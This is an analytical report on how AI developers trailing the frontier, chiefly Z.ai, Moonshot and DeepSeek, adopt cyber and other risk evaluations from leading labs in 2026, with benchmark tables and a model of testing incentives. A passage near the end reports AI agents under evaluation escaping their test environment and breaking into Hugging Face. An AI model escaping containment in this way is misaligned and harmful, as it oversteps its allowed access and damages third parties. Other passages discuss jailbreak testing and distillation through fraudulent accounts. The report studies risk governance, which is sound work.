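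By then Anthropic had stopped listing CyberGym, the test on which Z.ai did best. CyberGym was in Anthropic's May card but not among the five cyber evaluations it listed for Opus 5 in July. On Z.ai's card, all eight models score between 77 and 85 per cent on CyberGym, and GLM-5.3 comes first. On ExploitBench the scores range from 24 to 78 per cent, and GLM-5.3 is well behind the two strongest American models. A follower that adopts only a leader's older tests may therefore look level with the leader when it is behind on harder ones. Z.ai avoided this by adding the harder tests, although it gave no results for the other three evaluations on Anthropic's July list or for a simulated network attack.

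The card also shows which kinds of risk test spread easily between companies. Its table has no tests for biological weapons or loss of control. The closest is PostTrainBench, which appears to measure how well a model can train another model and so has some bearing on automated AI research. Cyber tests are public, and a good score also helps to sell a model for programming. Z.ai lists its CyberGym result alongside its coding results and describes it as state of the art. A high score on a test of biological weapons knowledge would be bad publicity, so a follower has less commercial reason to publish its score, even if the test is free.

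### Other ways of learning what matters

Followers can take tasks from public benchmarks, and they can learn from system cards what leaders conclude from the scores. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was below its Critical threshold for cyber capability. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, the model had found flaws and produced building blocks for an attack, but it hadn't assembled a complete attack by itself. Other developers can take from this a threat model (an account of how harm would come about) in which the most important step is turning the parts into a complete attack. In its own card, Z.ai similarly distinguishes finding flaws from exploiting them, and reports that its largest gains were in exploitation. Z.ai doesn't name a score at which it would restrict a model, so it has adopted the leaders' measurements without the decisions that leaders base on them.

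Framework templates could fill that gap. METR's template includes reference scores from OpenAI's models, so a company that adopts it can set its own limits against a leader's results. But the existence of a template doesn't show that any company has followed it. A follower's published framework with the same conditions and similar limits would be better evidence, but Z.ai and three other followers in the Future of Life Institute's index had published no framework.

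Staff carry knowledge that companies don't publish. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions researchers moving from OpenAI to Mistral, and others moving from poorer laboratories to richer ones. These moves concern AI research in general. Someone who has trained models at a leading laboratory may know little about its biological tests, and Mistral's F for Risk Assessment suggests that hiring from a leader doesn't by itself transfer the leader's testing habits. An employee who had run those tests would transfer that knowledge more directly. If that person came from the safety community, however, the hire would also strengthen the follower's ties to that community, and an analyst could hardly separate the effect of those ties from the effect of the knowledge.

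Epoch AI also describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which a breakthrough at one laboratory convinces others that they can achieve it too. For example, several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. A follower can also learn from the breakthrough which danger to expect next, because it knows which capability it is trying to copy.

Government institutes sometimes test a follower's model directly, so the company learns which abilities worry officials and how its own model performs. For example, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released K3 and four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the parameters. Moonshot could therefore have used the findings before taking that irreversible step. Z.ai did not have that chance with CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2.

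The institutes tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, and the same scores appear on Z.ai's card a few weeks later. Z.ai's notes on ExploitBench mention running only GLM-5.3, so it probably copied the other scores. The Claude scores match those in The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The table compares these scores with the results in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which apparently used the same benchmark, since it used 41 flaws in the same engine. All the scores are percentages.

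| Model | CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 | Published elsewhere | Z.ai's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Not included | 32.2 | 32.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38 | 40 | 40.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57 | 69 | Not included |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not included | 78 | 78.0, listed as Fable 5 |

The last row matters when comparing Z.ai with Anthropic. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 is the public version and has cyber safeguards that Mythos 5 lacks. The score Z.ai lists under Fable 5 apparently measures what the model can do for a few vetted users. Members of the public would have had much more trouble getting the same help.

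### Cheaper tests and borrowed results

Inherited tests save a follower most of the work. To produce 185 browser tasks for ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues started with 403 candidates, rebuilt the version of the browser engine that contained each flaw, and checked that the flaw could still cause a failure. Running the finished benchmark is much cheaper. They estimated an average of $6.39 per task for GLM-5.1, or about $5,700 for all 898 tasks. Lee and Brumley published their code and ready-made test environments, so another developer can repeat the procedure without hiring specialists in browser attacks to design it. Z.ai even ran its cyber tests inside Claude Code, Anthropic's program for having a model do programming work.

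These savings should lead to more testing. In the earlier invented example, a full test costing $2 million was worthwhile if the chance of a missed danger was above 0.4 per cent. If an inherited test works as well and costs $200,000, the break-even chance falls to 0.04 per cent, so a developer much further from the threshold has reason to run it.

Somebody else's results can also reduce a developer's reason to test. Suppose a government will test the model in time for the developer to act, and will find four fifths of the problems that the developer's own test would have found. The developer's test then prevents harm only in the remaining fifth of cases. In the example, the chance that the test leads to prevention drops from 50 to 10 per cent, and the break-even chance of a missed danger rises from 0.4 to 2 per cent. If the developer's test is also cheaper, the break-even chance is 0.2 per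 cent, so the developer still has more reason to test than it had originally. It would have less reason than it had originally if the saving were small enough or the government's test thorough enough.

This substitution is reasonable only if the outside test covers the right danger and comes early enough, which for an open-weight model means before release. Outside testers also choose their own questions. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. None of the three benchmarks on Z.ai's card measures this ability directly, although ExploitBench comes close by giving the model the fix for a known flaw. Z.ai could have tested for this ability before release, and by October anyone could download the model.

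Companies rely on outside testers for ordinary benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a company called Proximal, and a benchmark's official evaluation service each supplied one score on the GLM-5.3 card. Z.ai itself ran the cyber tests on GLM-5.3, so in this case the tests built by others seem to have added to its testing. Only Z.ai could say whether it skipped biological tests because it expected a government to do them.

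Borrowed scores are also a risky substitute because small differences in procedure change them. Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent in CAISI's run and 69 per cent in the results Anthropic published at launch, a larger difference than the one between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Time limits also affect scores. ExploitGym gives each model two hours per task, which favours models that produce text quickly. Lee and Brumley point out that some models got about eight times as many turns as others under that limit, and they cap the number of turns instead. Z.ai tried to correct for speed by scaling the time limit to each model's usual output rate, and it also reported results for six hours. Kimi K3, the slowest of the three models it ran, solved 36 tasks in two hours and 70 in six. A developer that had read only the two-hour result might have underestimated K3's ability to carry out attacks by half.

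### When leaders influence the comparison group

The spread of tests from leaders to followers can be a form of interference, in which one developer's ties affect another's testing. If ties at Anthropic lead to tests that Z.ai adopts, Z.ai's testing no longer shows what Anthropic would have done without ties, because those ties have affected Z.ai's testing too.

Let b be the testing score every developer would have if no company had strong ties. Strong ties add t points to a developer's own score, and their influence on the rest of the industry adds s points to the score of each weakly tied developer. The observed difference is

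(b + t) − (b + s) = t − s

With invented values of b = 2, t = 5 and s = 2, strongly tied developers score 7 and weakly tied ones 4. An analyst would credit ties with adding three points, but they added five to the first group and two to the second. In an industry with four strongly tied developers and six weakly tied ones, the analyst would estimate a total gain of 4 × 3 = 12 points, but the true gain is 4 × 5 + 6 × 2 = 32. A funder who relied on the smaller figure might give up on ties that were working, partly because they also helped weakly tied developers and so narrowed the gap between the groups.

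The bias reverses if followers use the leaders' work as a reason to test less. If s is −1, weakly tied developers score 1, and the observed difference of six points overstates the effect of ties on a company's own testing. The sign of s depends on whether easier testing or relying on leaders' results has the larger effect, and it can vary by danger. For cyberattacks, where good public tests exist, s is probably positive. For biological weapons, where leaders and governments keep more details private, followers have less to adopt but can still assume someone else is checking.

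Not everything that Z.ai adopted is an effect of the leaders' ties to the safety community. Berkeley academics built CyberGym, and security researchers had reasons to study AI attacks whatever the leading companies believed about catastrophic risk. A benchmark that raises every developer's score by the same amount does not bias the comparison. Leaders had a larger part in ExploitGym, because their staff co-wrote it and they provided access to models with the safeguards off. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also have ordinary commercial reasons to want good security tests. The share of s that comes from ties to the safety community could therefore be much smaller than the share that comes from leaders in general.

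Adjusting for distance from the frontier doesn't remove interference, since equally capable followers can all read the same system cards. Dates help more, because if a weakly tied developer ran a test before any leader had reported it, a leader's report can't be the cause. Comparing dangers also helps. If inherited tests drive followers' testing, that testing should be concentrated on the dangers that have public tests. The GLM-5.3 card fits that pattern, but it fits the commercial explanation equally well, because cyber skill is a selling point for a programming model. A follower that ran a public biological test with no marketing value would be better evidence of the leaders' influence.

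Inherited tests should also become less useful as a follower catches up. Epoch AI argues that copying innovations and training on a leader's outputs mainly help a company catch up, while overtaking requires its own innovations. A developer several months behind can learn about most relevant dangers from tests that leaders have already run, but one that has caught up may face a danger nobody has built a test for. If it has only borrowed tests, it will be poorly prepared to find that danger.

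### Distillation and uneven capability

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. A follower that distills a rival's model can gain abilities without learning what the rival knows about the dangers of those abilities, and it may gain some abilities much more fully than others.

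DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, is an example where nobody was filtering the outputs. Epoch AI compares it with smaller Qwen models trained on those outputs. The smallest had 1.5 billion active parameters, while R1 had 37 billion. It reached 86 per cent of R1's score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, but only 47 per cent on the science test GPQA and 36 per cent on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. Differences in the tests' difficulty explain some of this, but a company that checked only MATH would still have badly overestimated how much of R1's ability it had copied.

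A leader can add to the unevenness by withholding some answers. *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's filters flag a request to the public Fable 5 as concerning cyberattacks, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. A rival that trained on Fable's answers would therefore get many examples of its ordinary programming but few of its best work on cyberattacks.

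The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible explanation for K3's results. K3 did well on general benchmarks but gained full control in none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the leading American models, tested without their outer safeguards, did so in about 20. If Moonshot trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and tool use, K3 could have picked up those skills without learning to build attacks. This is the outlet's inference, and the two government institutes don't discuss distillation in their assessment.

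The hypothesis depends first on whether Moonshot distilled Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, more than 3.4 million of them by Moonshot. Anthropic says it identified Moonshot partly by matching details of the requests to the public profiles of the company's senior staff. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a US House committee. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic described its evidence but did not publish the underlying records.

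In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, claimed more specifically that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports that the Chinese embassy called his comments "entirely unfounded" and that Moonshot did not immediately respond. The timing raises doubts, because Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before K3 came out and the US government had it withdrawn for part of that period. A pseudonymous commentator quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* claimed that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally in April or May, though that is also thin evidence. Moonshot could still have used Fable late in training, or relied on earlier Claude models. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* concludes from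 K3's quality that distillation contributed relatively little at most.

Proof of distillation still wouldn't show that filters caused K3's weakness. Anthropic says Moonshot was after abilities in reasoning, tool use, programming, data analysis and computer vision. If Moonshot never asked for attacks, it would have received few of them with or without a filter.

K3's weakness is also less unusual than the comparison with the strongest models suggests. In July K3 was about level with Claude Opus 4.8 on Artificial Analysis' general index. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32 per cent, much closer to Opus 4.8's 40 per cent than to the leading models' 76. Leaders' own models can be similarly uneven. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as better than before at finding flaws but still substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting them. And when Lee and Brumley tested eight public models in May, only GPT-5.5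 gained full control, and only on one flaw. A model a few months behind could easily have scored zero even if distillation had played no part in its training.

A follower can get past this stage, as GLM-5.3 did. It scored higher on ExploitBench than Opus 4.8, the model that answers flagged requests to Fable, and Z.ai attributes the whole improvement over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model. Filtering by leaders may have slowed some followers, but it evidently doesn't limit them permanently. A better test of the hypothesis would use pairs of equally difficult skills, only one of which leaders filter. The hypothesis would be much more convincing if K3 were weak only in the filtered skill of each pair and models trained without leaders' outputs didn't show the same pattern.

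If the hypothesis is right, a general index would place K3 closer to the frontier than its ability to attack computers warrants, making Moonshot's light cyber testing look more negligent than it was. Anthropic's filters would also have reduced a competitor's reason to test, which is interference through capability. This interference makes s smaller in the earlier formula and could make leading developers' ties seem to matter more for their own testing than they do. But Moonshot would still have had a good reason to test K3. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

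## DeepSeek-R1 and later catch-ups

If a developer tests little because its models are weak, it should test more once it catches up with the leaders. Since the start of 2025, three Chinese developers with weaker ties to the safety community than Anthropic has have made large jumps towards the frontier: DeepSeek with R1, Moonshot with Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai with GLM-5.3. These jumps were probably too quick for the developers' ties to have changed much.

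Most of these jumps came from further training a model the developer already had. Epoch AI estimates that training V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The total for R1 was 3.5 × 10²⁴, about 6 per cent more. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and K3.1 Pro builds on K3, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. A developer can therefore get much closer to the frontier within weeks and with little extra computing power. METR's template for trailing developers relies partly on forecasts of the computing power a future model would need to cross a limit, and such a forecast would have given little warning of R1.

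### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Four months earlier, OpenAI had released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. R1 scores 139.9 on the ECI, compared with 136.0 for o1-preview and 142.8 for the finished o1. The finished o1 was the first model to reach R1's level. Epoch AI dates the version of o1 it lists to 17 December 2024, so R1's time gap was about five weeks and its score gap was 3 points.

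| DeepSeek model | Release | ECI | Best available model | Score gap | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | 7 May 2024 | 124.4 | GPT-4 Turbo, 127.6 | 3.2 | 14 months |
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | 133.1 | o1, 142.8 | 9.7 | 3.5 months |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.9 | o1, 142.8 | 3.0 | 1 month |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | o3, 147.3 | 5.1 | 5 months |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 months |

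In the 25 days between V3 and R1, DeepSeek went from almost 10 points behind the frontier to 3 points behind. Most of V3's gap came from o1, which had raised the frontier by 6 points only nine days before V3 came out. Without o1, V3 would have been less than 4 points behind, so R1 brought DeepSeek back to roughly the position V3 would have had in early December. By the end of 2025 DeepSeek's score gap was more than twice as large as it had been with R1, so an analyst who classed DeepSeek as a frontier developer for the whole year would be wrong for most of it.

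#### What DeepSeek tested

DeepSeek's original paper on R1 described how the company had trained the model to be helpful and harmless. It reported no tests of whether R1 could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or whether it could escape human control. DeepSeek's report on V3, a month earlier, had none either. DeepSeek had moved much closer to the frontier without publishing any catastrophic-risk tests.

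In September 2025, *Nature* published a revised version of the paper with a safety report. DeepSeek had tested R1 on harmful prompts in many languages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. It rated R1's safety as moderate on its own, about the same as GPT-4o's, and better with the company's filters. DeepSeek also acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce more workable plans for something dangerous, such as making explosives, because it reasons better.

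These tests mostly measured how often R1 gives harmful answers, and they provide little evidence about how much those answers would help someone cause mass harm. They appeared eight months after DeepSeek released the parameters, and the company's filters don't cover copies that other people run. Peer review may have prompted DeepSeek to add the tests, in which case they weren't a response to R1's capability. DeepSeek doesn't appear to have built on them, since in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no safety framework and gave the company an F for Risk Assessment.

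#### How close R1 was in cyber capability

R1 was weaker at hacking than its general score suggests. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, includes results for several older models. R1 solved 16.7 per cent of the hacking tasks in Cybench, and GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent. But GPT-5 came out more than six months after R1, and models were improving quickly at these tasks. DeepSeek's May 2025 update, R1-0528, solved more than twice as many as the original R1.

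CAISI's table includes no American model from January 2025, so it doesn't show how far R1 trailed at release. R1's May update allows a fairer comparison, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 six days earlier. The table below gives scores in per cent, except for the ECI. CVE-Bench is a second cyber benchmark, built from publicly catalogued software flaws.

| Test | R1, January 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 |
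|---|---|---|---|
| ECI (general capability) | 139.9 | 142.2 | 143.4 |
| GPQA (science) | 72.6 | 81.3 | 78.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.3 | 73.3 | 66.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 25.4 | 44.6 | 66.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 46.9 |
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 26.7 | 36.0 | 66.7 |

The two May models were about one point apart on the ECI, and DeepSeek's was ahead in science and mathematics. But it scored 11 points lower on one cyber benchmark and 31 points lower on the other. The original R1 was even weaker at hacking, so it probably had a similar disadvantage against its rivals in January. DeepSeek had caught up much more in answering hard questions than in carrying out long technical tasks on a computer.

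DeepSeek's failure to publish cyber tests in January 2025 is therefore weak evidence against the distance explanation, because its model may not have been close to the frontier in that domain. The missing biological tests are harder to explain this way. R1 was good at science questions, and it scored 12 points higher on the ECI than GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models of early 2024. METR's template allows lighter testing only for models below the early-2024 level, so a rule like that would have required DeepSeek to test R1 fully.

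R1 also reached many more people than most open models. CAISI found that one month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as R1 had at that point. Wide use increases the harm a missed danger could do, which is a reason to test a model more, however far it is from the frontier.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. The new model scored 60 points on Artificial Analysis' index, up from 53 for GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That put it level with Kimi K3 and 3 points behind Claude Opus 5.

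The improvement in cyber capability was larger. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, up from 77.2 for its predecessor, and 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, up from 24.4. With a limit of six hours per task, it solved 130 ExploitGym tasks, up from 39. The gains were largest on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which test building attacks, but the best American model still scored higher on ExploitBench, at 78 per cent.

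These gains may not have shortened Z.ai's lag behind the leaders. AISI had put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in cyber capability, and Epoch AI later put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The two organisations used different tasks, so their results don't show whether the gap grew or shrank. GLM-5.3 is therefore better evidence of how a developer reacts when its model becomes more dangerous than of how it reacts when it gets closer to the frontier.

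#### What changed in Z.ai's testing

Z.ai had published no cyber results for GLM-5.2 and had no safety framework. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive cyber and potentially dangerous biology, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the cyber benchmark with it.

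Z.ai published three cyber benchmarks with GLM-5.3 and delayed releasing the parameters by two weeks, although subscribers could already use the model through Z.ai's own service. Z.ai said it would use the delay to test the model and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. It gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It also added safeguards against malicious requests and kept sensitive exploit features for vetted partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

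Gabriel Wagner, an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying open weights. His remark, which eWeek quotes, leaves open whether other laboratories had delayed models for safety reasons without saying so.

The benefit of the two weeks is less clear. The model card has no results from the safety work, so outsiders can't tell what the partners found or whether a bad result would have led Z.ai to wait longer. Some of the preparation did help defenders. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects and offered to scan such projects for bugs. But two weeks is little time for thousands of organisations to install fixes, and Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control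 how people modified the model once the parameters were public.

Z.ai also treated two models in the same family differently. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company released the parameters of GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion, while those of GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion, were still pending. Smaller models are usually weaker, so the distinction may have been sensible, and cyber scores for Flash would have shown whether it was.

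#### An expected surprise

Z.ai wrote in the model card that GLM-5.3's cyber capability had developed faster than it expected. This suggests that the company ran the tests, saw the results and then became more cautious, as the distance explanation would predict. However, Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise on cyber tasks. DeepLearning.AI's article reconciles the accounts by suggesting that Z.ai wanted a model that could find flaws and got one that was also much better at exploiting them.

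A company that trains a model for a skill needs to measure that skill, so some of Z.ai's new cyber testing may be ordinary product development. The two-week delay is better evidence of concern about risk, since it gave competitors time to respond and didn't improve the model's benchmark scores.

Biology helps check whether Z.ai tested more because it was near the frontier in general, since it wasn't selling GLM-5.3 as a biology product. SaferAI had found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both biology and cyber. If general nearness to the frontier were the reason, one would expect biological tests too, but Z.ai published none. It may have kept them private because results about weapons are sensitive, though it could have said that it had run such tests without giving details.

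### From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Its previous model, K2.6, was 13 points behind the best available model on Artificial Analysis' index in June, and K3 was within a few points. When the British and American government institutes tested K3 before Moonshot released the parameters, it scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

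K3 did better on The Last Ones, the simulated network attack with 32 steps. UK AISI and CAISI reported that it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. That is close to the 16 steps AISI had recorded for Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older. K3, which an open-weight developer was about to release, also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

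The institutes' overall estimate of K3's cyber capability is more uncertain than those for other models because K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a few evaluations, leaving ExploitBench's 41 tasks as the estimate's only basis. The Decoder described the same results differently, writing that K3 can complete the network attack, but not reliably. An attacker who can retry at low cost may not need much reliability, although AISI's simulation has no defenders to notice failed attempts.

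*Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot released the weights on schedule under a restrictive licence, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that a technical report came with them. The large jump in general capability therefore led to no visible delay. Moonshot could have found the government results reassuring because they placed K3 far below the leaders, but the results also gave reason for caution because they showed that K3's safeguards hadn't prevented it from attempting attacks.

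#### Removing cyber data

Moonshot took a different approach with K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October 2026. During development, the company found that material about cyberattacks and tasks in finding software flaws had got into mid-training, in which a developer continues training on selected text, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards. Moonshot removed this material from both stages and kept general programming, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

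Moonshot also measured the effect of the precautions on its internal benchmark. K3.1 Pro found and exploited 81.0 per cent of the flaws, while a similar version without the precautions managed 90.5 per cent, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The precautions doubled the share of flaws that the model failed to exploit, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Comparing two versions of a model in this way provides unusually direct evidence that a safety measure works. But Moonshot chose and ran the benchmark, and nobody outside the company had verified the result when Moonshot announced it.

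The remaining capability was still much greater than K3's. IT之家 reproduces a table in which K3.1 Pro scores 74.7 per cent on ExploitBench, more than twice K3's score in July. K3.1 Pro roughly matched the average of the leading American models that the institutes had used to represent the frontier in July, three months earlier. Since then, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 91 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 100 per cent, so K3.1 Pro was well behind the leading models of its time.

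Two things likely kept the data removal from having a larger effect. Finding and exploiting flaws depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately preserved. K3.1 Pro also builds on K3, so removing data from the later training probably couldn't erase what K3 had learned. Other people could retrain K3.1 Pro on cyber tasks, since some test environments are public, but the model's size makes this difficult for individuals. IT之家 estimates that the parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, far too much for an ordinary computer.

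Moonshot explained its policy by saying it aims not to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If "frontier" here covers all models, open and closed, the threshold is relative, and GPT-6 Astra's perfect score makes it very easy to meet. Moonshot could then keep releasing increasingly dangerous models as long as a competitor had a stronger one, even a closed one with strict access controls.

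The policy would be stricter if it referred only to open-weight models. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scores 85.7 per cent on Moonshot's internal benchmark. K3.1 Pro scored above that before Moonshot removed the data and below it afterwards. But on ExploitBench, K3.1 Pro scores 20 points higher than GLM-5.3, and the table has no result for DeepSeek. Moonshot may therefore have extended the frontier of open-weight cyber capability even after removing the data.

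Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the deadline it had set, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that they are on Hugging Face. The licence has conditions for companies with large revenues or many users, but the ones Metro Libre describes concern payment and the display of the model's name, not misuse.

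Moonshot's published precautions are as narrow as Z.ai's. The table in IT之家 has three cyber tests and none for biological weapons or loss of control, though it lists BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, among the model's ordinary skills. K3.1 Pro scores 80.6 per cent on that benchmark, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra and about one point less than Claude Opus 5.5. On that evidence, Moonshot was much closer to the frontier in biology than in cyberattacks, so it had at least as much reason to test for biological dangers as for cyber ones.

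### Other possible causes in 2026

Z.ai and Moonshot became more cautious about cyberattacks between June and October 2026. Their models became much better at cyberattacks in the same months, but so many other things changed that capability is only one possible explanation for the caution.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their ExploitGym test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The incident showed that cyber-capable models could do damage without a malicious user, which might have made any developer more careful. But Moonshot still released K3's parameters on the date it had promised, after the incident had become public. It may have had too little time to change its plans, whereas Z.ai had several weeks. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in after safeguards had stopped American models from helping, which gave developers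 of open models an argument in their favour.

On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with strong cyber skills. He linked to the launch page of GLM-5.3, so he was responding to Z.ai's announcement and could not have influenced its decision to delay. In the same week that Z.ai announced the delay, researchers at the security company Dream reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government by open-source AI agents. That report could have influenced the decision only if Z.ai made the decision within days.

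**American limits on open models.** Axios wrote in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. A Chinese developer with foreign customers might hope to avoid restrictions by showing that it could regulate itself. But Z.ai had no binding American rule to obey, and The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks didn't cover open models. Moonshot had at least as much reason to worry as Z.ai, because the White House accused it in July of copying Anthropic's model, and it still released K3 on time. Fear of American limits may have contributed to the precautions in August and October, but it doesn't explain why they began with GLM-5.3.

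**Chinese export rules.** About a week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, China proposed to ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware, and to restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. The proposal was still open for public comment, according to the Indian Express. The published draft can't have caused the delay that Z.ai had announced two months earlier. Nor can it have caused Moonshot to remove the data, which must have happened before or during K3.1 Pro's training, and that training almost certainly began before the proposal. But a company that publishes a model for the whole world to download would have good reason to take such rules seriously, and the draft may have encouraged Moonshot to advertise what it had done. Officials may also have told companies privately what was coming.

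The Chinese government's earlier priorities were different. Graham Webster of Stanford told The Next Web's source that China's rules aim more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse. Chinese models seem to reflect this. When CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions, it repeated about 26 per cent of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. Differences in the training text could explain part of that gap, but the gap is also consistent with developers checking their models for what their government cares about. If Beijing now cares about cyberattacks, testing for them could spread among Chinese developers regardless of their ties or their distance from the frontier.

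Testing also increased everywhere. ExploitBench and ExploitGym first appeared in May 2026, only a few weeks before Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, which explains some of the difference between its June and August releases. It doesn't explain why Z.ai reported no CyberGym results in June, because that benchmark was a year old and Z.ai apparently knew about it. Governments also got faster, publishing their assessment of K3 before Moonshot released the parameters. A developer that expects a government to publish its model's cyber scores within days gains little by keeping its own results private.

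Greater wealth probably does not explain Z.ai's change. According to eWeek, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst called the company's commercial position unsustainable when GLM-5.3 came out, and its shares fell nearly 4 per cent that day.

### Separating capability from the date

The table lists the ExploitBench score, in per cent, for each of the four models released in 2026, and what each developer is publicly known to have done about cyber risk.

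| Model | Announced | ExploitBench | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 24.4 | No published cyber tests, parameters released at once |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 32.2 | Parameters released on schedule after a government test |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 54.4 | Published cyber tests, two-week delay, access for security partners |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October | 74.7 | Published cyber tests, cyber data removed from training |

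Developers took little visible action on models that scored below about a third on ExploitBench and considerably more on those that scored above a half. A response to a dangerous level of capability would explain this pattern, but growing public pressure would have produced the same table, because later models scored higher. This is the same overlap problem as before, with release dates in place of ties. To separate the two explanations, an analyst would need a low-scoring model from late in the year or a high-scoring one from early in the year.

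GLM-5.3 Flash may be a weak model of this kind. Z.ai released its parameters while holding back those of the larger GLM-5.3. Public pressure was the same for both, so the different treatment probably reflects a difference between the models. The capability explanation would gain some support if Flash were much worse at exploiting flaws, but if the two models were about equally good at it, the delay would look more like publicity for the flagship.

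DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash could provide the opposite comparison. It scored higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's internal benchmark, and DeepSeek faced the same Chinese rules and anxiety about hacking in October. If DeepSeek tested and restrained the model as Moonshot did, that would fit either explanation. If it neither tested nor restrained the model, then high cyber capability and the pressures of 2026 wouldn't be enough to make every developer with weak ties cautious, and differences between companies would matter more.

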